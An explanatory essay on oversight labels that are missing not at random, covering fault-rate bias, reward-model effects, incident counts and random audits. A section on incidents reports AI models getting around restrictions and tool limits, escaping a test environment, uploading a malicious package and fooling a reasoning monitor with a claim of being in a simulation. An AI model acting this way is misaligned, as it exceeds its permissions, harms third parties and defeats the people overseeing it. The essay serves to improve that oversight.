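# Learning from AI oversight labels that are missing not at random

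## Why reviewed outputs mislead

An oversight label is a human judgement of an AI output that developers use to evaluate or train the system, such as a user's thumbs-down, a reviewer's verdict on a flagged answer, or a grade from a spot check. Systems in wide use produce far more outputs than people can read, so most outputs never receive a label. The labelled outputs often differ from the rest, because the events that make somebody look at an output, such as a complaint or an automatic flag, happen more often when the output is bad. Statisticians describe the absent labels as missing not at random, a problem they first studied decades ago in surveys and medical research.

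Suppose an assistant produces 100,000 outputs in a month and 10,000 of them are faulty. Users rate 5% of the faulty outputs and 1% of the sound ones, and every rating is correct. The operator receives 500 ratings that report a fault and 900 that report none. Dividing 500 by 1,400 gives a fault rate of 35.7%, but the true rate is 10%.

More ratings would not correct this error. If users rated ten times as many outputs, covering 50% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, the operator would have 5,000 fault reports among 14,000 ratings. The estimated fault rate would still be an incorrect 35.7%, with a narrower margin of error.

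### The odds rule

The size of the error is easiest to see in odds, the number of faulty outputs for each sound one. Among all outputs, the odds are 10,000 to 90,000, or 1 to 9. Among rated outputs, they are 500 to 900, or 5 to 9. The odds are 5 times as high among rated outputs because faulty outputs are rated at 5 times the rate of sound ones.

In symbols, let Y = 1 mean that an output is faulty and R = 1 that it received a label. The share of all outputs that are both faulty and labelled is P(Y = 1) × P(R = 1 | Y = 1), and the share that are sound and labelled is P(Y = 0) × P(R = 1 | Y = 0). Dividing the first by the second gives

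odds of a fault among labelled outputs = k × true odds of a fault,

where k = P(R = 1 | Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | Y = 0). This k is the response ratio: how many times likelier a faulty output is to receive a label than a sound one. The two response rates matter only through their ratio, which is why the talkative users changed nothing.

With k = 5, a system with 1% faults appears to have 4.8%, and one with 30% appears to have 68%. Reviewed outputs can also make the fault rate look too low. A user who cannot tell that a citation is invented has no reason to complain about it and may well click thumbs-up, so k can fall below 1 for faults that are hard to see. At k = 1/5, the system with 10% faults would appear to have 2.2%.

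Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated the effect on a public collection of chatbot answers scored for quality by the language model GPT-4. They counted answers scoring at least 7 out of 10 as good, and 62.5% did. They then hid the scores and simulated users who responded to bad answers more often than to good ones, by a factor that varied by topic from 1 to 10. Averaging the resulting ratings gave an estimate of 26% good answers, which by the odds rule corresponds to an overall k of about 4.7. The error grew to 43 percentage points when the factor could reach 30, and was 2.5 points when quality had no influence on who responded. Because the researchers set the selection themselves, the simulation shows how much error a given k causes, but not what k is in real products. Estimating that requires actual feedback rates.

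### Why the ratings alone cannot settle the matter

Anyone who knows k can divide it out: odds of 5 to 9, divided by 5, are 1 to 9. But computing k requires knowing how many outputs were faulty, and that is the unknown the operator started with. The operator has two counts, 500 bad ratings and 900 good ones, and needs three quantities: the fault rate, the response rate to faulty outputs and the response rate to sound ones. Morandi and Viswanathan make the same tally for each topic in their data, two equations in three unknowns. Very different systems would have produced the operator's numbers exactly:

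| True fault rate | Share of faulty outputs rated | Share of sound outputs rated | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.92% | 27 |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| 35.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.8% | 0.56 |

A quantity is identified if unlimited data, combined with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The fault rate here is not identified. An operator who reports 35.7% has chosen the row with k = 1, usually without noticing that there was a choice.

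Choosing the model that best fits the ratings doesn't help either, since every row fits them perfectly. In the simulation, a model that assumed equal response rates to good and bad answers within each topic predicted the observed counts about as well as the best model Morandi and Viswanathan tried, but it missed the true quality by 26 points.

### Three ways for a label to be missing

Whether an analyst can generalize from labelled outputs to all outputs depends on what determines which outputs get labelled. The standard vocabulary goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when it is safe to ignore the process that made data go missing. The original definitions cover any pattern of missing values in a data table. Oversight is a simpler case because the operator records features of every output (its topic, length and the user's language) and only the label can be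 missing.

Labels are *missing completely at random* when every output has the same chance of receiving one. For example, a reviewer who picks 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs at random will find about 100 faults, give or take sampling error. Here k is 1 and the plain average is fine.

Labels are *missing at random* if the chance that an output is labeled may depend on its recorded features but, given those features, not on whether it is faulty. The name is confusing because this condition is weaker than purely random labeling. Suppose 20,000 of the outputs are medical and 30% of them are faulty, while 5% of the other 80,000 are faulty, which again makes 10,000 faults. Reviewers check a random 10% of the medical outputs and 1% of the others. They find 600 faults in 2,000 medical reviews and 40 in 800 others, for a naive rate of 22.9%. Because the reviews are a random sample within each group,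 the operator can estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all outputs: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Labels are *missing not at random* when the chance that an output gets a label still depends on whether it is faulty, even after the analyst accounts for all recorded features. This happens when users complain about wrong medical answers more than about right ones, and splitting the data by topic doesn't remove the bias. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook introduction, gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often under heavy objects, so an object's weight affects whether it gets recorded.

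The overall response ratio does not distinguish these last two conditions. In the medical example, reviewers labelled 6.4% of all faulty outputs and 2.4% of all sound ones, so the overall k is about 2.7 even though k is exactly 1 within each group. Labels are missing not at random when k differs from 1 among outputs with the same recorded features, so the condition depends partly on what the operator records. If reviewers choose what to read solely by a filter's score for suspicious content, and the operator keeps the scores, the labels are missing at random. If the operator deletes the scores, the same labels become missing not at random, unless the remaining features contain all the information the scores gave about faults.

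No test on the operator's own data can decide between the two, because it would need the fault status of the unlabelled outputs. Statisticians also use the terms inconsistently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that authors sometimes apply the phrase only to the pattern of missing data that occurred, and more often to every pattern that could have occurred. The second, stronger reading suits oversight, because labels keep arriving and the assumption has to hold for future ones too. Seaman and colleagues also note that "missing completely at random" does not appear in Rubin's paper, and that practitioners may take "ignorable", the usual word for a missing-data process that an analysis can leave out, to mean they can forget that data are missing. The 22.9% above illustrates that mistake, since the raw average was more than double the true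 value even though the labels were missing at random.

Corrections for missing labels depend on propensity and overlap. The propensity of an output is the probability that an output with its recorded features receives a label, which is 10% for medical outputs in the example and 1% for the others. When labels are missing not at random, the propensity averages over outputs with different chances of being labelled. In the running example, with no features recorded, it is 1.4% for every output, although faulty outputs have a 5% chance of a rating and sound ones a 1% chance. Overlap is the condition that every kind of output has some chance of a label. User ratings don't meet this condition for anything that users never see, such as the intermediate steps of an AI agent working in the background. No labelled output can stand in for these steps, even if selection doesn't depend on whether an output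 is faulty.

### What selection does to a trained classifier

Developers also use labelled outputs to train classifiers that predict which new outputs are faulty. Here the news is better, at least under one condition. The simplest such classifier is logistic regression, which assumes that

log odds of a fault = a + b·x,

where x stands for the recorded features, the slopes b give the weight of each feature, and a is the intercept, the log odds when all features are zero. The odds rule holds separately for every value of x. If k is the same everywhere, the log odds among labelled outputs are therefore (a + log k) + b·x. The slopes have not moved. Only the intercept is off, by log k, which is 1.61 for k = 5.

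Epidemiologists have relied on this result for half a century. In a case-control study, they recruit most of the people who have a disease and a small fraction of those who do not, then compare the two groups' past exposures. This design deliberately makes the response ratio enormous. *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, a chapter by Breslow and Day for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, derives the intercept shift from Bayes' theorem. The derivation treats each person's inclusion as a separate event, but real studies fix the numbers of cases and controls in advance, so a full proof took more work. Anderson supplied one in 1972 for features with a limited set of values, and Prentice and Pyke (1979) extended it to the general case in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*. They showed that researchers can fit the ordinary logistic model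 as if they had followed people forward in time, and that the usual standard errors for the slopes are also correct.

So a classifier trained on the 1,400 ratings could still rank outputs correctly from safest to riskiest, but its probabilities would be too high. It would put an output with a true 2% risk at 9.3%, and one with a true 50% risk at 83%. An operator who blocks everything above a predicted 50% would be blocking everything above a true risk of 17%. The statistics software company SAS gives the same warning about predicted probabilities and false-positive rates in a technical note, and adds that an analyst who knows the true rate of events in the population can correct for the sampling. An AI operator usually doesn't know that rate.

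The condition is that selection depends only on the fault. Breslow and Day emphasize that sampling may differ between strata that the analysis treats separately, but must not depend on the risk factors under study. Researchers who run a case-control study can try to enforce this, but nobody enforces it on users, who may notice faults more easily in some tasks than in others. A programmer whose code crashes knows at once that something is wrong, while a person who asked for advice about a lease may never find out.

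Let 60,000 of the 100,000 outputs be code, with 5% faults, and 40,000 be advice, with 17.5%. That is 3,000 and 7,000 faulty outputs, the usual 10,000. Users are 20 times likelier to rate faulty code than sound code, but only twice as likely to rate faulty advice as sound advice. Suitable response rates reproduce the 500 and 900 ratings from the start, up to rounding:

| | True fault rate | k | Ratings reporting a fault | Ratings reporting none | Apparent fault rate |
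|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 20 | 198 | 188 | 51% |
| Advice | 17.5% | 2 | 302 | 712 | 30% |

Code is much safer than the other product, but it looks much worse in the reviewed outputs. A classifier with topic among its features would therefore mark code as the riskier topic, and a team that relied on it would assign its engineers to the wrong product. The ranking reverses whenever the ratio between the two k's (here 10) exceeds the ratio between the true odds (here about 4), so a modest difference in k is enough to swap two topics of similar quality.

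Assuming a single k for all topics does not solve the problem. Morandi and Viswanathan tried a model in which response rates could differ between good and bad answers but had to be the same in every topic. It overcorrected, estimating the share of good answers at 85% when the true share was 62.5%.

### How labels train a reward model, and a reward model trains another model

Human labels also shape the AI system itself, usually through a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the standard method. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single score, and train the whole model to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The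 usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any answer, including the great majority that no person will read.

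Those scores train the second model, which users will talk to. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the second model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this training as maximising the expected score of the model's own answers, often minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. People's judgements reach the second model only through the scores, so any error that selection has put into the scores becomes part of what the model is trained to maximise.

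Some selection errors cancel during training. The second model chooses among answers to a given prompt, so only differences between their scores matter, and a shift that is equal for all of them has no effect. If the score is a log odds and k varies only with the topic of the prompt, the mix-up between code and advice would not affect the training target, though it would ruin a quality report. A k that varies among answers to the same prompt does not cancel. Suppose users are 20 times as likely to rate a clumsy answer when it is faulty, but only twice as likely when the answer is polished. Then, of two answers with the same true risk, the polished one scores higher by log 10, or about 2.3 points, and the second model can raise its reward by polishing faulty answers instead of fixing them.

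### Missing labels and wrong labels

All of this assumed that the existing labels are correct, but they are often wrong. This is a separate problem from missing labels, because it would remain even if every output had a label. Lambert lists several habits that produce such errors in preference data: raters favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them, and the opening words of an answer sway them too much. Ratings can also measure a user's approval instead of the output's quality.

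Wrong labels and missing labels need different remedies. If a tenth of the users who rate a sound output press thumbs-down by accident, the running example has 590 fault reports among 1,400 ratings, or 42%. A careful second reviewer who rechecks all 1,400 would catch the 90 slips and bring the figure back to 35.7%, but no closer to the true rate of 10%, because rechecking adds no information about the 98,600 unrated outputs. A random sample judged by the same careless users would remove the selection but keep the slips, giving a figure of 19%.

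When an operator records unrated outputs as having no fault, some missing labels become wrong labels. In the running example, this gives 500 faults in 100,000 outputs, a rate of 0.5%, and records 9,500 faulty outputs as sound. The earlier estimate from the same ratings was 35.7%, and the true rate, 10%, lies between the two.

Wang and colleagues study a version of this in which missing implicit feedback, such as a user not copying an answer, is treated as a negative label. Users copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act, so they may have liked an uncopied answer but had no use for a copy. They point out that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, even if they enjoyed it. If users like 80% of the answers in both settings, but copy 50% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational ones, then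 treating every uncopied answer as a failure gives a success rate of 40% for factual answers and 4% for conversation.

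## Tracing how an output comes to be reviewed

Whether labels are missing at random depends on how outputs come to be labeled. An operator who wants to correct for selection therefore has to start by listing every route by which the product's outputs reach someone who judges them, and noting what the chance of a label depends on along each route. The table covers the common routes. Its fourth column gives the likely error in the fault rate if the operator simply averages that route's labels.

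| Route | What the chance of a label depends on | Kind of missingness | Likely error in the raw fault rate | Fields to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot check | A random draw | Completely at random | None beyond sampling error | Draw probability; every output drawn, including any that nobody finished reviewing |
| Flag from a classifier score that the operator keeps | The score | At random, but no overlap below the cut-off | Too high, with no information below the cut-off | Score of every output, flagged or not; cut-off; classifier version |
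| Flag from a score that the operator did not keep | Whatever in the output raised the score | Not at random | Too high | Full output and classifier version, so that the operator can compute the score again |
| Reviewer's hunch | Anything that caught the reviewer's eye | Not at random | Usually too high | Reviewer; reason for opening the output; outputs the reviewer saw and passed over |
| Complaint | Whether the user noticed a fault, and what it cost them | Not at random | Far too high for visible faults; hidden faults hardly appear | Channel; time between output and complaint |
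| Thumbs rating | The user's reaction and habits, and the design of the form | Not at random | Too high for obvious faults, too low for hidden ones | Whether the buttons were on screen; interface version; user |
| Copying, or silence | Whether the user liked the output and had a use for it | A positive signal or nothing | Too low if silence counts as approval, too high if it counts as failure | Whether the user saw the output and could copy it; type of task |

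The second row is less safe than it sounds. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs, and reviewers read all 2,000 and find 600 faults. The score alone determines whether an output's chance of review is 1 or 0, so the labels are missing at random. But 9,400 of the 10,000 faults lie below the cut-off, where nobody looks. The operator learns that 30% of flagged outputs are faulty but has no labels for the other 98,000.

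Many routes to review have more than one stage, and selection can happen at any of them. If the reviewers have time for only half of the 2,000 flagged outputs and pick the ones that look suspicious, they might open 420 of the 600 faulty ones and 580 of the 1,400 sound ones. They would then report a 42% fault rate for a queue where the true rate is 30%. Keeping the classifier score doesn't help, because the reviewers chose within the queue on grounds nobody recorded. Shuffling the queue and reading from the top would avoid the problem.

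Each label also needs a record of how its output came to be reviewed. If an operator pools 1,000 random spot checks (100 faults) with the 1,400 user ratings (500 faults), the fault rate comes out at 25% (600 of 2,400). The spot checks alone give the correct rate of 10%, but the operator can't separate them from the pool if the label file has no column for the review route.

The operator needs to keep the scores, the topics and the state of the screen for every output, including the 98,600 that received no label. A propensity is the share of all outputs of a given kind that are reviewed, so it can't be estimated from labelled outputs alone. Some of this information, such as whether the rating buttons were visible, can't be reconstructed later.

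### How often users respond

Few companies publish their feedback rates. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports them for Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The study sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. In 6,300 conversations containing about 36,000 turns, they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, or 2%. The researchers attribute the low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

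A low response rate is not in itself evidence of bias. Whether there is bias depends on k, and the Cider figures don't give separate response rates for good and bad answers.

To get more data, Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up prompt and used it to rate the previous answer. About 7% of turns were negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral; the rest were opening prompts, which had no previous answer to rate. This method yields 13 times as many signals as the thumbs buttons, but it also has a selection problem. The researchers suggest that developers express displeasure more often than praise because a correction helps them get a better answer and praise doesn't. An operator who discards the neutral turns would conclude that 88% of answers disappointed developers, while one who counts neutral as satisfied would conclude that 8% did.

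The last answer in each conversation has no follow-up and so gets no score. It may be the answer that solved the problem or the one after which the developer gave up. Over a longer period, some users also drop out of the data entirely. Developers whose prompts were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). If unhappy users leave, the remaining ratings come increasingly from people who like the product.

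The thumbs ratings provide only weak validation for such a signal. Nam and colleagues found a statistically significant association between the two, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a non-neutral tone. Because developers felt strongly enough to react twice in those turns, the turns are a poor guide to the thousands that drew no reaction.

Feedback in ordinary chatbot conversations is similarly lopsided. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort user messages in a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.51% were renewed attempts at the same request with some feedback attached, and 4.77% repeated the request without adding anything. The attempts with feedback outnumbered the positive messages 21 to 1, but they include cases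 where people refined their own wording or asked for more detail, and a request for more detail does not always mean that the first answer was faulty.

The measured amount of feedback depends heavily on how feedback is defined. Jin and colleagues count nearly as many messages with feedback as opening requests. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, another analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, which found feedback in roughly 39,000 of them, under 4%. Differences in users' behaviour can hardly explain a gap that large. An operator comparing feedback rates between products or years would first need to check that both rates use the same definition.

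Conversation length also affects which outputs are reviewed. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of the user messages they examined after the fifth turn were renewed attempts with feedback. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. A reviewer who draws turns at random is therefore 2.5 times as likely to land in a given ten-turn conversation as in a given four-turn one. Random draws of turns are fine for estimating the fault rate per answer, but they would overstate the share of conversations that go badly. The operator can compute either figure by logging which conversation each turn belongs to and its position there.

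Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability bears most directly on k, because users who can't check an answer will find it hard to report that it is wrong. The researchers then built an interface with six aids aimed at these barriers and had 20 people complete one task with it and one with ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more and better feedback with the aids.

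Response rates partly depend on the feedback form. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint project with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined the forms of 32 AI products. They found forms that were hard to discover, used unclear terms and paid little attention to what the user would gain. Improving such a form can change the apparent fault rate even when the product stays the same. Suppose a product generates 10,000 faulty and 90,000 sound outputs, and a redesign raises the response rate from 5% to 15% for faulty outputs and from 1% to 10% for sound ones. The ratings then cover 1,500 faulty and 9,000 sound outputs, and the apparent fault rate drops from 35.7% to 14.3%. A team that didn't log the interface version might mistake this drop for an improvement in the model.

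Frik and colleagues describe user feedback as potentially more representative than the judgements of trained annotators. This may well be true of the tasks, because real users bring real problems, but it doesn't follow that the rated outputs are representative, because users respond to so few of them and choose which ones.

### How the search affects a count of incidents

Developers also publish counts of serious incidents, which include only the incidents someone found. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's model Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic writes that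 the cases it has "identified to date" had minimal real-world impact. That claim extends to undetected cases only if severity did not influence which cases were found.

Complaints may be of little use for faults like these. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October that Claude had sent a false homicide tip to their website. People who receive such a message have little reason to suspect that an AI system sent it, and are even less likely to know which company to complain to.

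An earlier investigation shows that the number of incidents a company knows about can depend on whether something prompts it to search. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, in which it found three incidents.

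In an alignment assessment that September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, dating from January. Its automated search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the incident in them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

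Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Neither is a fault rate for Claude in general, because the 141,006 runs were all cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and 98% of the 481 million transcripts were ones that the first scan did not pass on. The rates also depend on whether incidents or runs are counted, since one of the four incidents comprised four separate runs against the same target.

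The wide search is fairly good evidence that few comparable break-ins remain undiscovered, because an attack over the internet should leave an address in the transcript. It is weaker evidence about milder cases, such as those in the October report that Anthropic considers significantly less severe.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. One type of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after the fact, caught two but missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. If an operator relied on that monitor to choose which outputs people review, faults with a convincing excuse would be among the least likely to be labeled.

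### Why a test on the labels cannot settle the question

A statistical test on the operator's counts cannot replace this tracing. As the running example showed, the counts of 500, 900 and 98,600 fit both k = 1 with 35.7% faults and k = 5 with 10%. The two accounts differ only in the number of faults among the unlabelled outputs, about 35,200 in the first and 9,500 in the second. The operator never sees those faults, so any test computed from the counts gives the same result under both accounts.

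Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this holds in general. Their theorem allows for several measurements per subject, any of which may be absent, and a single fault label is the simplest case. Start with any fitted model in which labelling depends on the fault. For outputs with recorded features x, it implies three quantities:

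- P(R = 1 | x), the share that receives a label
- P(Y = 1 | R = 1, x), the fault rate among labelled outputs
- P(Y = 1 | R = 0, x), the fault rate among unlabelled outputs

The observed data give information only about the first two. If we keep those two and set the third equal to the second, labelled and unlabelled outputs with the same features have the same fault rate. The labels are then missing at random, and the fit to the observed data does not change. In the running example, this changes the fault rate among unlabelled outputs from 9.6% to 35.7%, which turns the account with k = 5 into the one with k = 1.

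Researchers have nevertheless published tests of one assumption against the other. Molenberghs and colleagues point to tests that Diggle and Kenward ran in 1994, and stress that the results hold only if the assumed alternative model is correct. Suppose reviewers grade outputs on a numerical scale, and an analyst assumes that the grades of all outputs would follow a bell curve. If low grades are scarce among the reviewed outputs, the analyst will conclude that bad outputs tended to go unreviewed. But if the full set of grades was lopsided, low grades could be scarce even if quality had no effect on which outputs were reviewed. The analyst's conclusion depends on the bell-curve assumption, which the reviewed outputs cannot confirm.

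For fault labels, the missing-at-random counterpart is the assumption that unlabelled outputs are as faulty as labelled ones with the same features. Operators make this assumption whenever they average their ratings by topic, so it is a weak objection to call the counterpart artificial, even though Molenberghs and colleagues concede that it generally falls outside the conventional families of models.

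### Partial evidence from late and prompted responses

Evidence about selection has to come from outside the basic table of labels. Survey researchers often get it by comparing people who answer at once with people who answer only after a reminder, on the theory that reluctant respondents resemble those who never answer. An operator can do the same. After the first 1,400 ratings, 9,500 faulty and 89,100 sound outputs remain unrated. If a reminder brings in ratings for 2% of the faulty ones and 1% of the sound ones, the second wave contains 190 faults in 1,081 ratings, or 17.6%.

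The drop from 35.7% to 17.6% suggests that eager raters had been reporting faults disproportionately, but it doesn't show how much further the rate would fall. An operator who assumed that silent users resemble late raters would estimate an overall fault rate of 17.8%, which is closer to the true 10% but still much too high. Late ratings can also mislead in the opposite direction, because some faults take time to surface. A user may discover a bad clause in a lease months after asking about it, so late ratings may contain more faults because users have learned more.

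Randomised prompts give firmer evidence. After the system produces each output, the operator tosses a coin and asks the user for a rating only if it lands heads. If each group has 50,000 outputs, about 5,000 in each are faulty. Without a prompt, users rate 250 faulty and 450 sound outputs as before, so 35.7% of the ratings report a fault. If users rate 40% of the faulty outputs and 20% of the sound ones when prompted, they rate 2,000 faulty and 9,000 sound outputs, so 18.2% of the ratings report a fault.

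If the operator recorded the prompt as another feature, a missing-at-random model would again fit perfectly, but it would imply that 18.2% of prompted outputs and 35.7% of unprompted ones are faulty. The operator knows this is false, because the coin toss that decided whether to prompt came after the output existed and can't have changed its quality. So labels in at least one group must be missing not at random, as long as the prompt doesn't alter the verdicts themselves, for instance by annoying people into pressing thumbs-down.

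The odds rule also lets the operator compare the response ratio, k, between the two groups. The odds of a fault are 5 to 9 in the unprompted ratings and 2 to 9 in the prompted ones, so k is 2.5 times as high without the prompt. The true values of k here are 5 and 2, but 2.5 and 1, or 10 and 4, would produce the same result. Choosing among these pairs requires further assumptions, and with those assumptions randomised prompts can also support a correction. If the two groups had shown the same share of faults, the operator would have learned only that the prompt left k unchanged, whatever its value.

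## Setting aside reviews for random sampling

Randomised prompts show how k differs between two groups, but not its value in either. The most dependable way to find that value is a random audit, a review of randomly sampled outputs in which the operator sets and records each output's probability of selection.

Suppose the operator draws 1,000 of the month's 100,000 outputs at random and reviewers find 100 faults. The estimated fault rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. The 1,400 user ratings outnumber these reviews, but the estimate from them is 35.7%.

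Dividing the odds of a fault among the ratings (5 to 9) by the odds in the audit (1 to 9) gives a k of 5, with a 95% interval of about 4.0 to 6.3 from sampling error in both sources. The operator could instead count how many of the audited outputs users had also rated, but that count would include only about 5 faulty outputs and 9 sound ones. Either way, users and reviewers have to mean the same thing by a fault. If users press thumbs-down over an answer's tone and reviewers check only its facts, the comparison mixes the effect of which outputs users choose to rate with disagreement about what counts as a fault.

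The audit should come before any statistical correction, because every correction depends on an assumption about why some outputs went unlabelled. The audit needs no such assumption, since its outputs are chosen at random. An operator who later relies on a correction will also need randomly chosen labels to check it.

An audit's precision depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the number of outputs. A thousand reviews would give the same margin of 1.9 points even if the product had generated 100 million outputs. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews. Results for a single topic are less precise because they rest on fewer reviews. If 200 of the 1,000 audited outputs are medical and 30% of those are faulty, the margin for medical outputs is 6.4 points.

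### Finding out what the flags miss

Random reviews are especially useful alongside an automatic filter. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs, and reviewers read all 5,000 and find that 4,000 are faulty. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, is 80%. Its recall, the share of all faulty outputs that it flags, also depends on the 95,000 outputs that nobody has read. These include the other 6,000 faulty outputs, so recall is only 40%, but the operator couldn't learn this from the review queue.

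The operator audits 500 randomly chosen unflagged outputs. Reviewers should find about 32 faults, or 6.4%, which implies 6,080 faults among the 95,000 unflagged outputs. Estimated recall is then 4,000 / (4,000 + 6,080), or just under 40%. The 95% interval for the unflagged fault rate runs from about 4.3% to 8.5%, so the interval for recall runs from 33% to 50%. Drawing the 500 from all outputs, flagged and unflagged, would give a less precise estimate. That sample would contain about 50 faults, 20 of them flagged, and the interval for recall would run from 26% to 54%.

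*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) describes a check of this kind. Its researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to find the mental health conversations in a larger OpenAI collection. Three clinicians then reviewed every conversation the model had marked as relevant or borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected, without knowing how the model had labeled each one. If they judged more than 5% of the rejected conversations relevant, the team searched again with a broader rubric.

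Hiding the source of each item is a good idea for any audit, because reviewers who know that an output passed the filter may read it less carefully. A fixed 5% threshold is harder to defend, because whether a given fault rate is acceptable depends on how many outputs went unflagged. In the running example, a 5% fault rate among unflagged outputs would mean 4,750 missed faults, more than the 4,000 the classifier caught.

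OpenAI has a monitoring system that passes only suspicious-looking interactions to human reviewers. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the system misses in real traffic. A random audit of the unflagged traffic would address this directly, but it would take reviewers' time and have them read interactions that gave no cause for suspicion. This would conflict with an aim of the design, which OpenAI presents as a way to limit how many interactions people read.

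### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

The recall calculation combined flagged outputs, all of which the reviewers read, with unflagged outputs, of which they read 1 in 190. The general formula for such mixtures comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. If yᵢ is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one, and πᵢ is the output's chance of review, then

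estimated number of faults = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over the reviewed outputs.

Each flagged fault counts once and each unflagged one counts 190 times, which gives 4,000 + 32 × 190 = 10,080.

The estimator is unbiased: its average over many repeated draws equals the true number of faults. Each output has probability πᵢ of entering the sample, where it adds yᵢ / πᵢ to the total, and otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore πᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ = yᵢ, and adding these up over all outputs gives the true count. This holds whatever the faults look like and however bad the classifier is. The estimator also works whether or not the same item can be drawn twice, according to Penn State's lesson *Unequal Probability Sampling*.

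The formula requires overlap and a known chance of review for each output reviewed. When reviewers pick outputs on a hunch, that chance is unknown, and estimating it afterwards takes further assumptions. Very small chances are also a problem, because a single unlucky draw can dominate the estimate. A faulty output that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of review counts as 10,000 faults if it is reviewed.

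Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, sampled police reports with unequal probabilities to check bc2, a language-model tool they helped develop. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision without seeing a suspect's race, and bc2 removes names, mentions of race and similar clues from police reports. The researchers collected 4,879 reports from 42 states and gave each a known chance of human review: 3.84% if its narrative had under 250 words and 0.715% if it was longer. This selected 78 short reports and 25 long ones. They used the human labels to correct the judgments of a second language model that had read all the reports, and estimated that 3.3% of redacted narratives still contained something the law requires to be removed.

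Prosecutors' offices had reported incomplete redaction in only 0.698% of the reports that bc2 processed in 2025. The two figures describe different documents, and the second language model was strict, so the gap doesn't measure under-reporting. The differences between the offices' own records are better evidence. Contra Costa County listed missed race-related information as the reason for abandoning 678 of 17,933 referrals, or 3.8%, while San Luis Obispo County listed it for 2 of 10,737, or 0.02%. Police reports differ between counties, but a 200-fold difference with the same software suggests that the offices also differ in what they notice or write down.

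### Dividing reviews between groups

Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing a fixed number of reviews among groups of outputs, known as Neyman allocation. To estimate the overall fault rate as precisely as possible, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of outputs in the group and p is its fault rate. Large groups get more reviews, and so do groups with a fault rate near 50%, where each verdict is hardest to predict. If reviews in one group cost more than in another, the operator also divides by the square root of the cost. The fault rates are unknown at the start, so the operator has to guess them from a small pilot, and should give every group some reviews in case the guess is wrong.

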